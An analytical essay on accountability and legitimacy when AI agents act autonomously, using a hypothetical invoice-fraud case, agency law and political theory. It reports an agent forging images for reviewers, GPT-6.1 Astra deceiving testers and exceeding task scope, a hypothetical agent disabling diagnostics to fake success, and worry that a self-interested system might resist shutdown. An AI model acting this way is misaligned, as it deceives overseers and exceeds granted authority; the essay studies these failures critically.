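# Accountability and Legitimacy When AI Agents Act on Their Own

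## What AI agents do, and what accountability and legitimacy mean

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps with tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment service. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of model used in chatbots. But an agent can send the model's output straight to a bank, a database or a stranger's inbox, while a chatbot shows it to a person, who decides what to do with it. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and handle paperwork, and one task may take dozens or hundreds of steps without a person checking each one.

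An AI agent acting on its own raises a problem of accountability, meaning who has to answer when a step goes wrong. It also raises a problem of legitimacy, meaning what makes its action one that somebody rightfully took, beyond being fast and turning out well. Both problems are older than computers. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of what scholars have meant by accountability, describes how elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year. The party doing the work may now be software, which holds no office and owns no money.

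### The loop and the harness

A language model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into work. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the permissions in force and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, so the model can use the result to choose its next step. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, and by then, Bolin notes, it may have made hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt grows too long, the software replaces it with a condensed version, so the model may choose its later steps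 based on a summary of its earlier ones.

A run is one task carried out in this way, from instruction to finish. Nobody writes its steps in advance. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photograph, sorts the expense and submits it. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy, and then adjust its plan based on what it learns. A standing order at a bank also moves money unattended, but it follows a script that somebody could have read beforehand.

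Engineers call the surrounding software the harness, though they disagree about how much the word covers. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, and counts the tools separately. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, use it for the whole layer that connects model output to outside action: tools, permissions, memory, records, stopping points and means of recovery. The wider sense suits questions of accountability better because it covers most of what an organisation can set beforehand or inspect afterwards. Two parts of the harness are especially important: the trace, which is a step-by-step record of what the agent did, and checkpoints, where a person or a rule can stop the agent before it continues. A capable model does not automatically come with either, and protection can be uneven within a single product. For example, Codex confines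 its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

For this reason, it is a mistake to judge an agent system only by how good its model is. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write such a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts in and U the person or institution that delegates the task. Even a weak model can hold broad credentials, and being highly capable does not give a model any power to act. Zhu and Cai deliberately leave out the people affected by the action, who are not part of U because they may suffer the consequences without having delegated anything.

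### Why an action differs from an answer

A wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody relies on it, and before then a person can check, doubt or ignore it. Zhu and Cai describe the move to agents as a shift from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention, which can take effect before anyone has time to check it. Once an agent has called a payment service, the money is on its way, and a checkpoint after the payment "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo put it. The closing message that the user reads describes actions already taken, and if it is short, it can leave out the step that mattered.

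Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some of the best figures from real use on how often agents act without a person approving the action first. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests they were still watching it. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by many kinds of agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

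Those numbers are fairly reassuring about the average case, but 0.8% of that sample is still about 8,000 actions. The figures also come from one company's customers, and Claude classified the actions. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a bad edit can often be undone more easily than a mistake in accounts work.

### An invoice paid to the wrong account

In a hypothetical case, a developer makes a model, and a trading company, the deployer, gives its accounts department an agent built on that model. The agent can access the invoice inbox, the supplier register and a payment service. It may make payments of up to $10,000 without approval, and the company has set no rule about changes to suppliers' bank details. An employee, the user, types "clear the overdue invoices" and turns to other work.

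The run takes three minutes and 40 steps. One of the overdue invoices is for $9,400, from a supplier that delivered its goods weeks ago. The agent reads an email from a fraudster posing as that supplier and giving new bank details. It changes the supplier's record to match and pays the $9,400 into the fraudster's account. It then reports that the overdue invoices are clear, although the supplier has received nothing.

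The company is the principal, the party the agent acted for. The supplier is a third party, someone who was affected by the action but did not deploy or instruct the agent.

Each step, on its own, looks like ordinary bookkeeping. The fraud required only a false statement, which a tired human clerk might also have believed. It did not even require prompt injection, a related attack Anthropic warns about, in which someone hides commands to the agent inside material it processes.

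When an AI agent acts on its own, people naturally ask who is responsible. They usually mean several questions at once: whether the agent was able to do what it did, whether anyone had allowed it to, who must explain it, and who must put it right. The party that allowed the action, the one that must explain it, and the one that must put it right can all be different.

### Could the agent do it?

The agent was plainly able to make the payment, because the model selected the call, the harness held working credentials and the payment service accepted them. The $10,000 limit also worked as the company had set it, since it capped the size of a payment but did not restrict where the money went. But Zhu and Cai point out that a correct tool call does not show that anyone authorised the action or that it produced the result the user wanted.

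### Had anyone allowed it to?

Authority is a right to act that someone else has granted, and granting it is delegation. The law has precise terms for this, developed for human agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software is not a person, so the rules do not apply to it directly, but the distinctions are useful. An agent has *actual authority* to take an action when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take that action.

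Instructions are never complete, so the Restatement extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A teaching text on Open Casebook illustrates the rule with a request to repair a car's brakes. The example raises the questions of whether the request must specify the socket size, and whether it covers ordering parts or opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Changing a supplier's bank details is roughly comparable to ordering the parts. Clearing invoices will sometimes require it, but many finance departments would treat it as a separate decision that needs a phone call. Neither the employee's four-word instruction nor the company's settings establishes whether the agent has authority to make the change.

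The Restatement also recognises *apparent authority*, which exists when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. An agent can therefore exceed the authority its principal meant to give it and still bind the principal.

Legitimacy is a broader notion than either, and philosophers developed it for governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe in its authority, from a normative one, in which it has to meet some standard of justification. On one widely held normative view, a government can get people to obey it and still lack the right to rule. An accounts program rules nobody, so the comparison is limited, but an action can still succeed without anyone having had the right to take it.

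If the new bank details had been genuine, the supplier would have been paid and nobody would have complained, but it would be just as doubtful whether the agent was entitled to change the record. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu (2026) treats the legitimacy of a delegation as separate from how well the system performs, and proposes five conditions for it, including authorisation and a bounded scope (the set of actions the delegation covers). A principal's permission is not enough for legitimacy either, because a company can instruct its agent to do something the company itself has no right to do. Political philosophers dispute whether legitimacy comes from the procedure behind a decision or from the values the decision serves, and much of the disagreement about agents is over the same question.

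### Who must explain it?

*Responsibility* is the loosest of these terms. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes causal responsibility, where someone's conduct played a part in an event, from moral responsibility, which philosophers often tie to control and knowledge. If a running child knocks a guest into a vase, the guest has helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame for it. Cranefield and Oren also distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the duty to see that a task gets done, from backward-looking responsibility, a link to a failure after it has happened. The employee had forward-looking responsibility for the invoices. Whether the employee is also to blame for the fraud depends on what a person could have known or controlled during those three minutes. If the same doubt applies to everyone else involved, the case begins to look like a *responsibility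 gap*, a harm for which someone should be responsible but nobody fairly is.

*Accountability* is narrower, at least as Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He wanted to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable at all, so he needed a definition he could check against the facts. He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, court, auditor or parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave a parliament to act on it. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens considers the actor to be merely providing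 information.

Much of what is called accountability fails this test. Transparency fails it because an organisation can publish its records without any particular body scrutinising them. Control in advance also fails it, so the $10,000 limit made nobody answerable, even if it was sensible. Shi and DiFranzo apply the same reasoning to traces. A log of all 40 steps may serve as evidence when somebody holds the company to account, but keeping the log does not by itself make the company accountable.

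The agent could no doubt produce a fluent explanation of why it changed the supplier's record. On Bovens's definition, this would inform the forum, but the obligation would remain with a person or an organisation. Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful about software as a participant. They imagine an earthquake relief operation in which a delivery robot explains to a human operator why it arrived late, and the operator responds by changing the rule the robot had followed. This use of account-giving is probably underrated, but people still make the judgements and order the remedies in their example.

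The invoice case involves several relations of this kind. The employee answers to a manager. The company answers to its auditors and, if the supplier sues, to a court, which can question the company even though it never delegated anything to it. The developer may owe the company an explanation under their contract. Bovens calls having several forums the problem of many eyes, because each forum applies its own standard. The auditors will care about the missing rule on bank details, while the court will care about the debt.

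Outside this literature, people use "accountability" inconsistently. In many businesses' project charts, the "responsible" people do the work and a single "accountable" person makes the final decision. This usage describes rank and involves no forum. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. Bovens's definition leaves out things that other writers care about, such as responsiveness to the public, but one can check whether a given arrangement meets it.

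### Who must put it right?

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise put it right. Duff uses the word to mean being open to blame or conviction, but his main example shows why explaining and paying are separate duties. A driver who hits a parked car owes the owner an explanation at once, before anyone knows whether the driver was at fault. The explanation may remove the blame, for instance if a small boy had run into the road, but the repair still has to be paid for.

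The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability. An insurer could pay the supplier $9,400 without anyone explaining how a single email led to a change in a bank record. Someone could also explain the change frankly and in detail while the supplier remains unpaid.

The company probably still owes the supplier, since paying a stranger does not usually settle a debt. It is much harder to decide who should finally bear the loss. The company may try to recover it from the developer, the bank or an insurer. The fraudster deserves to pay but is the least likely to be found. Money is also only part of putting things right. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy. Paying the invoice is redress, and covering the supplier's losses from the delay is compensation. Requiring a person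 to confirm every change of bank details helps prevent a repeat. Disciplining the employee is a sanction, which does not benefit the supplier.

### Six views

People can agree on every fact of the invoice case and still disagree about what was wrong with it and what ought to change. Six views recur:

- Reliable results are enough: if agents pay invoices more accurately than clerks do, an occasional loss is a cost to reduce and insure against.
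- An agent's action needs delegated authority, and without it even a correct payment is one that nobody had the right to make.
- The people and companies behind an agent always answer for it, however many steps the software took alone.
- Some harms leave nobody fairly responsible, because no person had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame.
- Accountability must be built into the system that runs the agent, through permissions, traces, checkpoints and a way for people like the supplier to challenge what it did.
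- Agents should have legal duties or standing of their own, so that the law can address the agent as well as the people around it.

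## The view that reliable results are enough, and the argument against it

On the results-based view, an agent earns the freedom to act alone much as a new clerk does. A manager checks the clerk's payments closely in the first month, samples them in the sixth and eventually stops looking. If an agent builds a better record than the clerk's, supporters see no reason to restrict it just because it is software.

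The moral case for this view is stronger than it may first appear, because mistakes and delays both harm people. Suppose that clerks send ten payments in every 1,000 to the wrong place, and an agent sends five. If a company keeps the clerks because it can discipline them, five more suppliers in every 1,000 go without their money, and they might well prefer fewer mistakes to having somebody to blame. Suppliers also go without money while payments wait for approval, and people easily overlook this harm because no single action caused it.

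Many users already extend trust in this way, as the greater use of automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users suggests.

### What agents have shown they can do

The best-known measure of what an agent can do alone comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and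 was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have paid for. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who decided in 2025 how much freedom agents deserve would have relied on figures that were soon badly out of date.

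AI companies also rely on agents for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still decide which results to pursue and whether to deploy a model.

### How far the record goes

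An agent with a 27-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. Few companies would let a clerk who failed that often handle their money. METR also warns that the figure does not mean an agent can safely work unattended for 27 hours, because the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and could be distorted by a few broken ones. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but an accounts department would want them measured before relying on an agent.

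Agents also fail in patterns. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is dangerous unless a company can tell in advance which tasks its agent will fail, in which case it is useful.

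Results from ordinary work are more uneven than those from benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

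Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. An extrapolation from METR's data to 1 September 2026 put the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with 80% success, at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because the 26.7 hours was estimated from a separate index of model capability, not measured directly by METR. Even if the true gap were a tenth of that size, a company would be unwise to set an agent's freedom by its benchmark score.

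None of this settles whether agents err less than the people they replace, the comparison on which the results-based view depends. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, and the Remote Labor Index uses finished professional work as its standard, so neither gives a human error rate. Some older studies do. Zhu and Cai cite two tests of computer use, WebArena and OSWorld, in which people completed 78% and 72% of the tasks. Agents at the time completed less than 15% on either test. Those agent scores are out of date, but the human scores show that people fail at routine computer work quite often. To make the comparison for a particular job, a company would have to count both its clerks' errors and its agent's.

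It would also have to check the results properly. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, tested whether AI reviewers could replace its human ones. 新智元 reports that the AI reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted forged images of its model, and a reviewer could detect the forgery only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

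An agent's good record may be partly the work of people. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the reliability of "autonomous" systems typically depends on people whom customers never see, such as data annotators and junior operators who correct the output. If a company dismisses those people because the agent has performed well, the agent's results may get worse.

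### Good results and consent

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf asked how the European Union could be legitimate when its citizens had so little direct say in what it did. One possible answer is output legitimacy, which political choices have when they effectively promote the welfare of the people they govern. He distinguished this from input legitimacy, which choices have when they reflect what those people want, and the distinction fits this dispute well. Scharpf linked the two kinds to the phrases "government for the people" and "government by the people". Consent is a convenient shorthand for input legitimacy, though he was concerned with a community's shared will more than with each person's agreement.

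An independent central bank shows the appeal of output legitimacy. The public doesn't vote on interest rates, and many people accept this because they expect experts to keep prices more stable than politicians would. Supporters of the results-based view can defend an agent in the same way. The supplier in the invoice case didn't choose the company's bookkeeping software or its clerks, and just wants to be paid.

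The comparison also shows that the agent's defenders still have to supply institutions that hold it to the public's interests. A legislature gave the central bank its task and can change that task. Scharpf did not assume that officials would produce good results unaided, and he discussed the institutions that keep them working for the public, including elections and independent expertise. He also treated input and output legitimacy as complementary in a working democracy. A company that relies only on its agent's record uses the output half of his account without the institutions that supported it.

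It also matters whose welfare counts. For Scharpf, it was the welfare of the people subject to the decision. But a company keeps its own agent's record, and naturally measures what the company wants. In the invoice case, the agent reported that the overdue invoices were clear, and the company could have recorded that as a success until the supplier complained.

### Grading autonomy by evidence

Several authors agree that autonomy should depend on evidence, but they ask for evidence of more than a high success rate. Zhu and Cai propose *justified delegation*, in which a deployer should allow an agent a wider range of actions only as evidence accumulates that its authority has clear limits, that people can trace where its information and actions came from, that the system detects failures and recovers from them safely, and that human control suits the task.

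They call for stronger evidence and controls the further an agent goes along any of three dimensions. Its authority can range from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions that a person approves, to changing things directly. Its work can last for a single response, a long task that it can resume, or a recurring duty. Its surroundings can be a simulation that someone can reset, a live service with firm limits, or a shared social or physical setting where damage is hard to undo.

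Under this proposal, the agent in the accounts department might first draft payments for a clerk to send. If that goes well, it could pay established suppliers whose bank details have not changed. It would gain the power to change those details last, after the company had tested whether it could spot a false request and recover the money. Zhu and Cai offer their proposal as a heuristic rather than a certified score, so the company would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

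DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, takes a similar position, based on experience with scientific computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He would set limits according to the possible harm, how uncertain the action is, how easily someone could reverse it, and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. On this approach, a less capable model that must seek review can be safer than a more capable one with direct access and sparse records. Both proposals give weight to the agent's record, but they also require limits, detection and recovery, which somebody in the organisation has to set up and maintain.

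### The argument, premise by premise

Critics of the results-based view can accept all the evidence of progress and still argue that capability without clear responsibility is insufficient. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Capability is a matter of what an agent can do, how often it succeeds and how fast it works.
2. Permission, answerability and repair are relations between people or organisations. Someone grants a right to act, someone owes an explanation, and someone owes a remedy.
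3. No gain in capability creates any of these relations by itself.
4. Capable agents still make errors, and speed multiplies them.
5. The people whom those errors harm have a claim to an explanation and a remedy.
6. Therefore, however capable an agent is, it is not enough to put it to work without settling who permits its actions, who answers for them and who repairs the harm.

The claim that capability cannot create permission is hard to deny. Even a superb driver needs to ask before taking a neighbour's car. A more capable agent can help people meet their obligations, for instance by writing a clearer account of what it did or by spotting a wrong payment in time to recall it, but the obligations remain theirs.

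A defender of results might answer that insurance would be enough, since an automatic fund could repay every supplier within a day without finding anyone at fault. This could be an excellent arrangement, perhaps better than what most suppliers have now. But somebody would have to create the fund, pay into it and decide disputed claims. The fund would repay suppliers because people had taken on a duty to pay, so it is hardly a counterexample to the argument.

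The main disagreement is probably over whether someone who has been fully compensated is still owed an explanation. For a late invoice, many people would say no, or at least would not care much. Saying no is harder when an agent has wrongly closed someone's medical file or deleted years of work. Explanations also have a practical use, because a company that pays in full without one may not learn what went wrong and may repeat the mistake.

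Greater capability can make the problem worse. Medsker and Virmani use the term *accountability vacuum* for a condition in which a system's power to act has outgrown the means of assigning responsibility and remedying harm. A company moves towards that condition if it gives its agent more to do each quarter without changing its complaints procedure, even if the agent's error rate is falling.

### What 99.9% means over a thousand runs

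A success rate of 99.9% is close to perfect for one step, but the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right and *n* is the number of steps, the chance of an error-free run is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.999 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.905, so an agent that makes 1,000 such runs a day will make at least one error in about 95 of them.

| Success per step | Error-free runs of 100 steps | Faulty runs in 1,000 |
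|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 634 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 95 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 10 |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 1 |

Improving the agent's reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% removes about nine in ten of the faulty runs. But if the company responds by giving it ten times as many runs, the daily number of faulty ones goes back to about 100.

The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of failing, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents often correct themselves, and if this one fixed four in five of its errors, the 95 faulty runs would fall to about 20. If errors tend to occur together, fewer runs will be faulty, but each of those will contain more errors. Many errors are also harmless, such as a badly named file.

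Supporters of the results-based view also have a fair objection to how critics use such numbers. Someone has to pay the invoices, so the agent should be compared with the clerks who would otherwise do it. If clerks get 99.8% of steps right, about 181 of the same 1,000 runs would be faulty, nearly twice as many as the agent's. Counting errors per day also makes a fast worker look worse than a slow one merely for doing more work.

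Speed does make repeated errors worse, however. Suppose a clerk and an agent each adopt the same bad habit, such as accepting new bank details by email, and the company takes five working days to notice. By then, a clerk who handles 20 runs a day will have applied the habit to 100 of them, and an agent that handles 1,000 a day will have applied it to 5,000. People may be unable to review the agent's work fast enough to notice any sooner. The agent can therefore perform better than the clerk on average and still do far more damage in its worst week.

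### Predicting consequences and bearing them

DeBardeleben offers a different reason why a good record is not enough. When an institution gives a person authority, it relies partly on the person knowing that they could lose their job or standing if they misuse it. This pressure exists before the person decides anything. An AI system has no career to protect, and when it causes harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

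DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off the diagnostic that reveals the problem, but either would invalidate the results. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that colleagues may find out. Engineers may retrain or shut down the agent afterwards, but on his account this is repairing a machine, and the prospect of it does not restrain the agent when it chooses.

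DeBardeleben argues that a model better at foreseeing consequences would not necessarily solve this, because predicting consequences is different from bearing them. An agent might correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault and choose it anyway, if its training or instructions reward finishing the job strongly enough. Better foresight makes agents safer in many ordinary cases, but it can also help an agent with the wrong objective find neater shortcuts.

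In the accounts department, a clerk who receives new bank details by email may phone the supplier partly out of fear of being the person who lost $9,400. The agent will phone only if its training, its instructions or a rule in the harness leads it to. DeBardeleben admits that such pressure on people is often weak and sometimes unfair. But it can also work in situations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

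The obvious reply is that autopilots and medical devices bear no consequences either, yet people trust them with their lives, and society holds manufacturers, airlines and hospitals responsible. DeBardeleben considers this reply partly right and does not want to shift blame from companies to software. But a company's liability determines who pays after a failure and does not stop the bad action itself. He therefore argues that the organisation's responsibility has to take effect before the agent acts, through narrow permissions, reversible changes and a separate process to approve what the agent proposes.

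The reply refutes any claim that a machine must be able to suffer before people may rely on it. Aviation shows that engineering and regulation can replace the fear that makes a person careful. But the reply does not support the view that results alone are enough, because an autopilot's record is not the only safeguard for passengers. Regulators approve it for a defined job, pilots can disconnect it, and investigators examine accidents. An autopilot can also do only a fairly narrow set of things, while an agent with an inbox and a payment service can combine them in ways that its deployer never considered. The asymmetry between people and machines is therefore a reason to build stronger controls around agents, but not by itself a reason to avoid using them.

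One could try to remove the asymmetry by giving AI systems something to lose. DeBardeleben thinks this is possible in principle, but warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

### A more capable model that strayed further from its task

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. During internal testing, the model tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond the scope of its tasks. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than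 its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions.

These are press accounts of a company's internal tests, and one model is not enough to show that greater capability generally makes agents worse at keeping to their tasks. It does show that a more capable model can be worse at this. That weakens the comparison between an agent and a clerk, because an old model's good conduct is a poor guide to a new one's. A clerk who has been careful for a year is still the same person the next year, but a company that moves its agent to a newer model may be putting something with no track record in charge of the bank account.

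The evaluation of how the model reported its actions matters for a similar reason, because a busy deployer learns much of what its agent has done from the agent's own reports. If the agent reports less honestly as it becomes more capable, its record can appear to improve while its conduct gets worse.

Supporters of the results-based view could reply that the episode proves their point, since OpenAI tested the model, disliked the results and kept it back. Deployers can measure whether an agent stays within scope and count that as a result, alongside speed and accuracy. This is probably the best version of the view. But a tester can mark an action as out of scope only if someone with the right to set the scope has already done so. A good record therefore includes evidence that the agent respects an authority that came from someone else.

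## The view that an agent's action needs delegated authority

On the delegated-authority view, an agent's action is legitimate only if someone entitled to authorise it did so, and only within the limits that person set. For example, if the trading company allows only its finance director to change suppliers' bank details, an accounts employee lacks that power and so cannot delegate it to an agent, however clear the instruction is.

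Supporters of this view value delegated authority because it lets people keep control of decisions they no longer make themselves. Whoever grants the authority can narrow it or take it back, and outsiders know whom to ask about it. If an agent acts on its own idea of what would be best, there is no such person to limit its authority or answer questions about it, even if the agent is usually right.

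### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

Mateescu takes the idea of delegation from the study of organisations, where a manager gives up some control in exchange for someone else's time or expertise. On this account, delegating to an AI system is legitimate if the people who delegate can still supervise the work, revise it and exercise their own judgement. That requires five conditions, and for each one Mateescu lists signs an assessor could look for and a typical failure.

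| Condition | Signs that it holds | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Users grant specific permissions and can revoke them | The agent's authority comes from default settings or a blanket consent |
| Bounded scope | Spending limits, task boundaries, rules on when to ask a person | The agent's activity spreads beyond what the user understood or approved |
| Intelligible oversight | Activity logs, explanations, summaries of actions | Users cannot follow the chain of delegation |
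| Contestability | Ways to override, reverse or appeal against an action | Nobody can effectively challenge an action once the agent has taken it |
| Preserved human capacities | Periodic reviews, confirmations that need real attention | People gradually lose touch with the work they supervise |

Mateescu argues that the authorisation condition is not met merely by using a product or accepting a platform's general terms, which is how people agree to much of their software. The oversight condition is less demanding. Users do not have to understand how the model works inside, but they must be able to work out what the agent did, why, and under whose authority.

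Mateescu worries most about *background delegation*, in which an agent keeps working for someone who rarely checks on it. Early scheduling assistants handled one kind of task, and users saw most of the results. Newer products can book travel, buy tickets and manage recurring errands while the user does something else. The user remains formally responsible for all of it but is less and less involved.

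The fifth condition responds to this worry, and it is the most debatable of the five. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. The survey cannot show that the tools caused the difference, and Mateescu acknowledges that it did not cover delegation to agents. It is also doubtful that losing a skill makes a delegation illegitimate. Someone who has not filled in a tax return for 20 years can still properly hire an accountant. The condition makes more sense for an organisation that relies on its staff to check an agent's work. If nobody in the accounts department can still recognise a suspicious invoice, staff approval of payments is a weak check.

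### Did "clear the overdue invoices" cover the new bank details?

The $9,400 payment was under the agent's spending limit, which is one of Mateescu's signs of bounded scope, but that may not be enough for the delegation to pass. A scope can also restrict the kinds of decision an agent makes or require fresh authorisation in certain situations, and the company had done neither for bank details.

It is reasonable to think the instruction covered the change, since clearing invoices sometimes requires one and the company had let the agent edit the supplier register. But the company may have allowed edits only so that the agent could correct addresses. The employee also did not know about the fraudster's email, so could hardly have had the change in mind.

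The instruction probably covered recording a change that the supplier had confirmed. It much less plausibly covered accepting an unconfirmed change, because the next step would send money to a new account. When an instruction is ambiguous and a mistake would be hard to undo, the delegated-authority view implies that the agent should stop and ask. The employee then has to make a phone call, which is little trouble for one invoice but would be a burden for every small uncertainty in a working day.

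The other conditions have similar weaknesses. The agent's closing message left out the change of bank details, so the employee could discover it only by reading the trace. The employee had about three minutes to stop the run but no reason to think it needed stopping. The supplier could complain to the company afterwards, but Mateescu describes contestability as something *users* need, and the supplier was not a user. The company could therefore meet all five conditions and still owe the supplier an answer that none of them requires.

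### Authority along a chain of agents

Companies increasingly run several agents together, with one splitting a task into parts and giving them to others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, argues that delegation also requires transferring authority and responsibility, with clear roles and boundaries and some basis for trust between the parties. Either party can be a person or an AI system, so an agent can also delegate to a person.

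An agent can easily pass a task and a permission to another agent, but responsibility is harder to transfer because a person or an organisation still has the duty to explain and repair a failure.

Tomašev and colleagues would match the controls to the task. They call for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, than on drafting the email or flagging a database entry. They also consider how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof automatically, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision.

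A company applying this test would have to consider actions together. A change to the supplier register is serious because an irreversible payment follows it, although on its own the change seems to need little control, since anyone can reverse it in seconds.

Long chains are also dangerous because agents can pass on a misunderstanding without questioning it. Organisation theorists use the term *zone of indifference* for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and standing instructions create a similar zone in current AI systems, because a model complies with any request that does not clearly break a rule. If agent A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding at A can reach C, and each agent becomes "an unthinking router".

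Suppose the trading company divides its accounts work among three agents. Agent A reads the fraudster's email and asks agent B, which maintains the supplier register, to update the record. B accepts the request because it comes from the company's own agent. Agent C then finds the new details in the register and sends the money. B and C followed their instructions, but only A saw the email, so only A had any evidence that something might be wrong.

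Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should challenge a permitted request, or ask a person to verify it, when the request is too ambiguous for its context. The idea is attractive, but training may work against it, since models tend to go along with whoever instructs them. They also recommend a steeper *authority gradient*, a larger gap in authority between the parties, for irreversible tasks. The term comes from aviation, where such a gap can stop people from communicating and so lead to errors. A steeper gradient could therefore make B and C even less likely to object, unless their instructions specify when they must.

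Zhu and Cai propose *justified delegation*, in which authority is one of several requirements. A company could not justify a delegation just by signing the right form or pointing to a good success rate.

Zhu and Cai want authority to shrink or stay the same at each handoff in a chain of agents. No agent further down should receive more permission than the principal intended to give, and the record should link the final action to that principal. They also separate an agent's memory from its authority. An agent that remembers last year's task should not automatically keep permission to perform it, because policies may have changed and different people may be affected. Lasting permissions need conditions for renewal, a budget and a way to cancel them.

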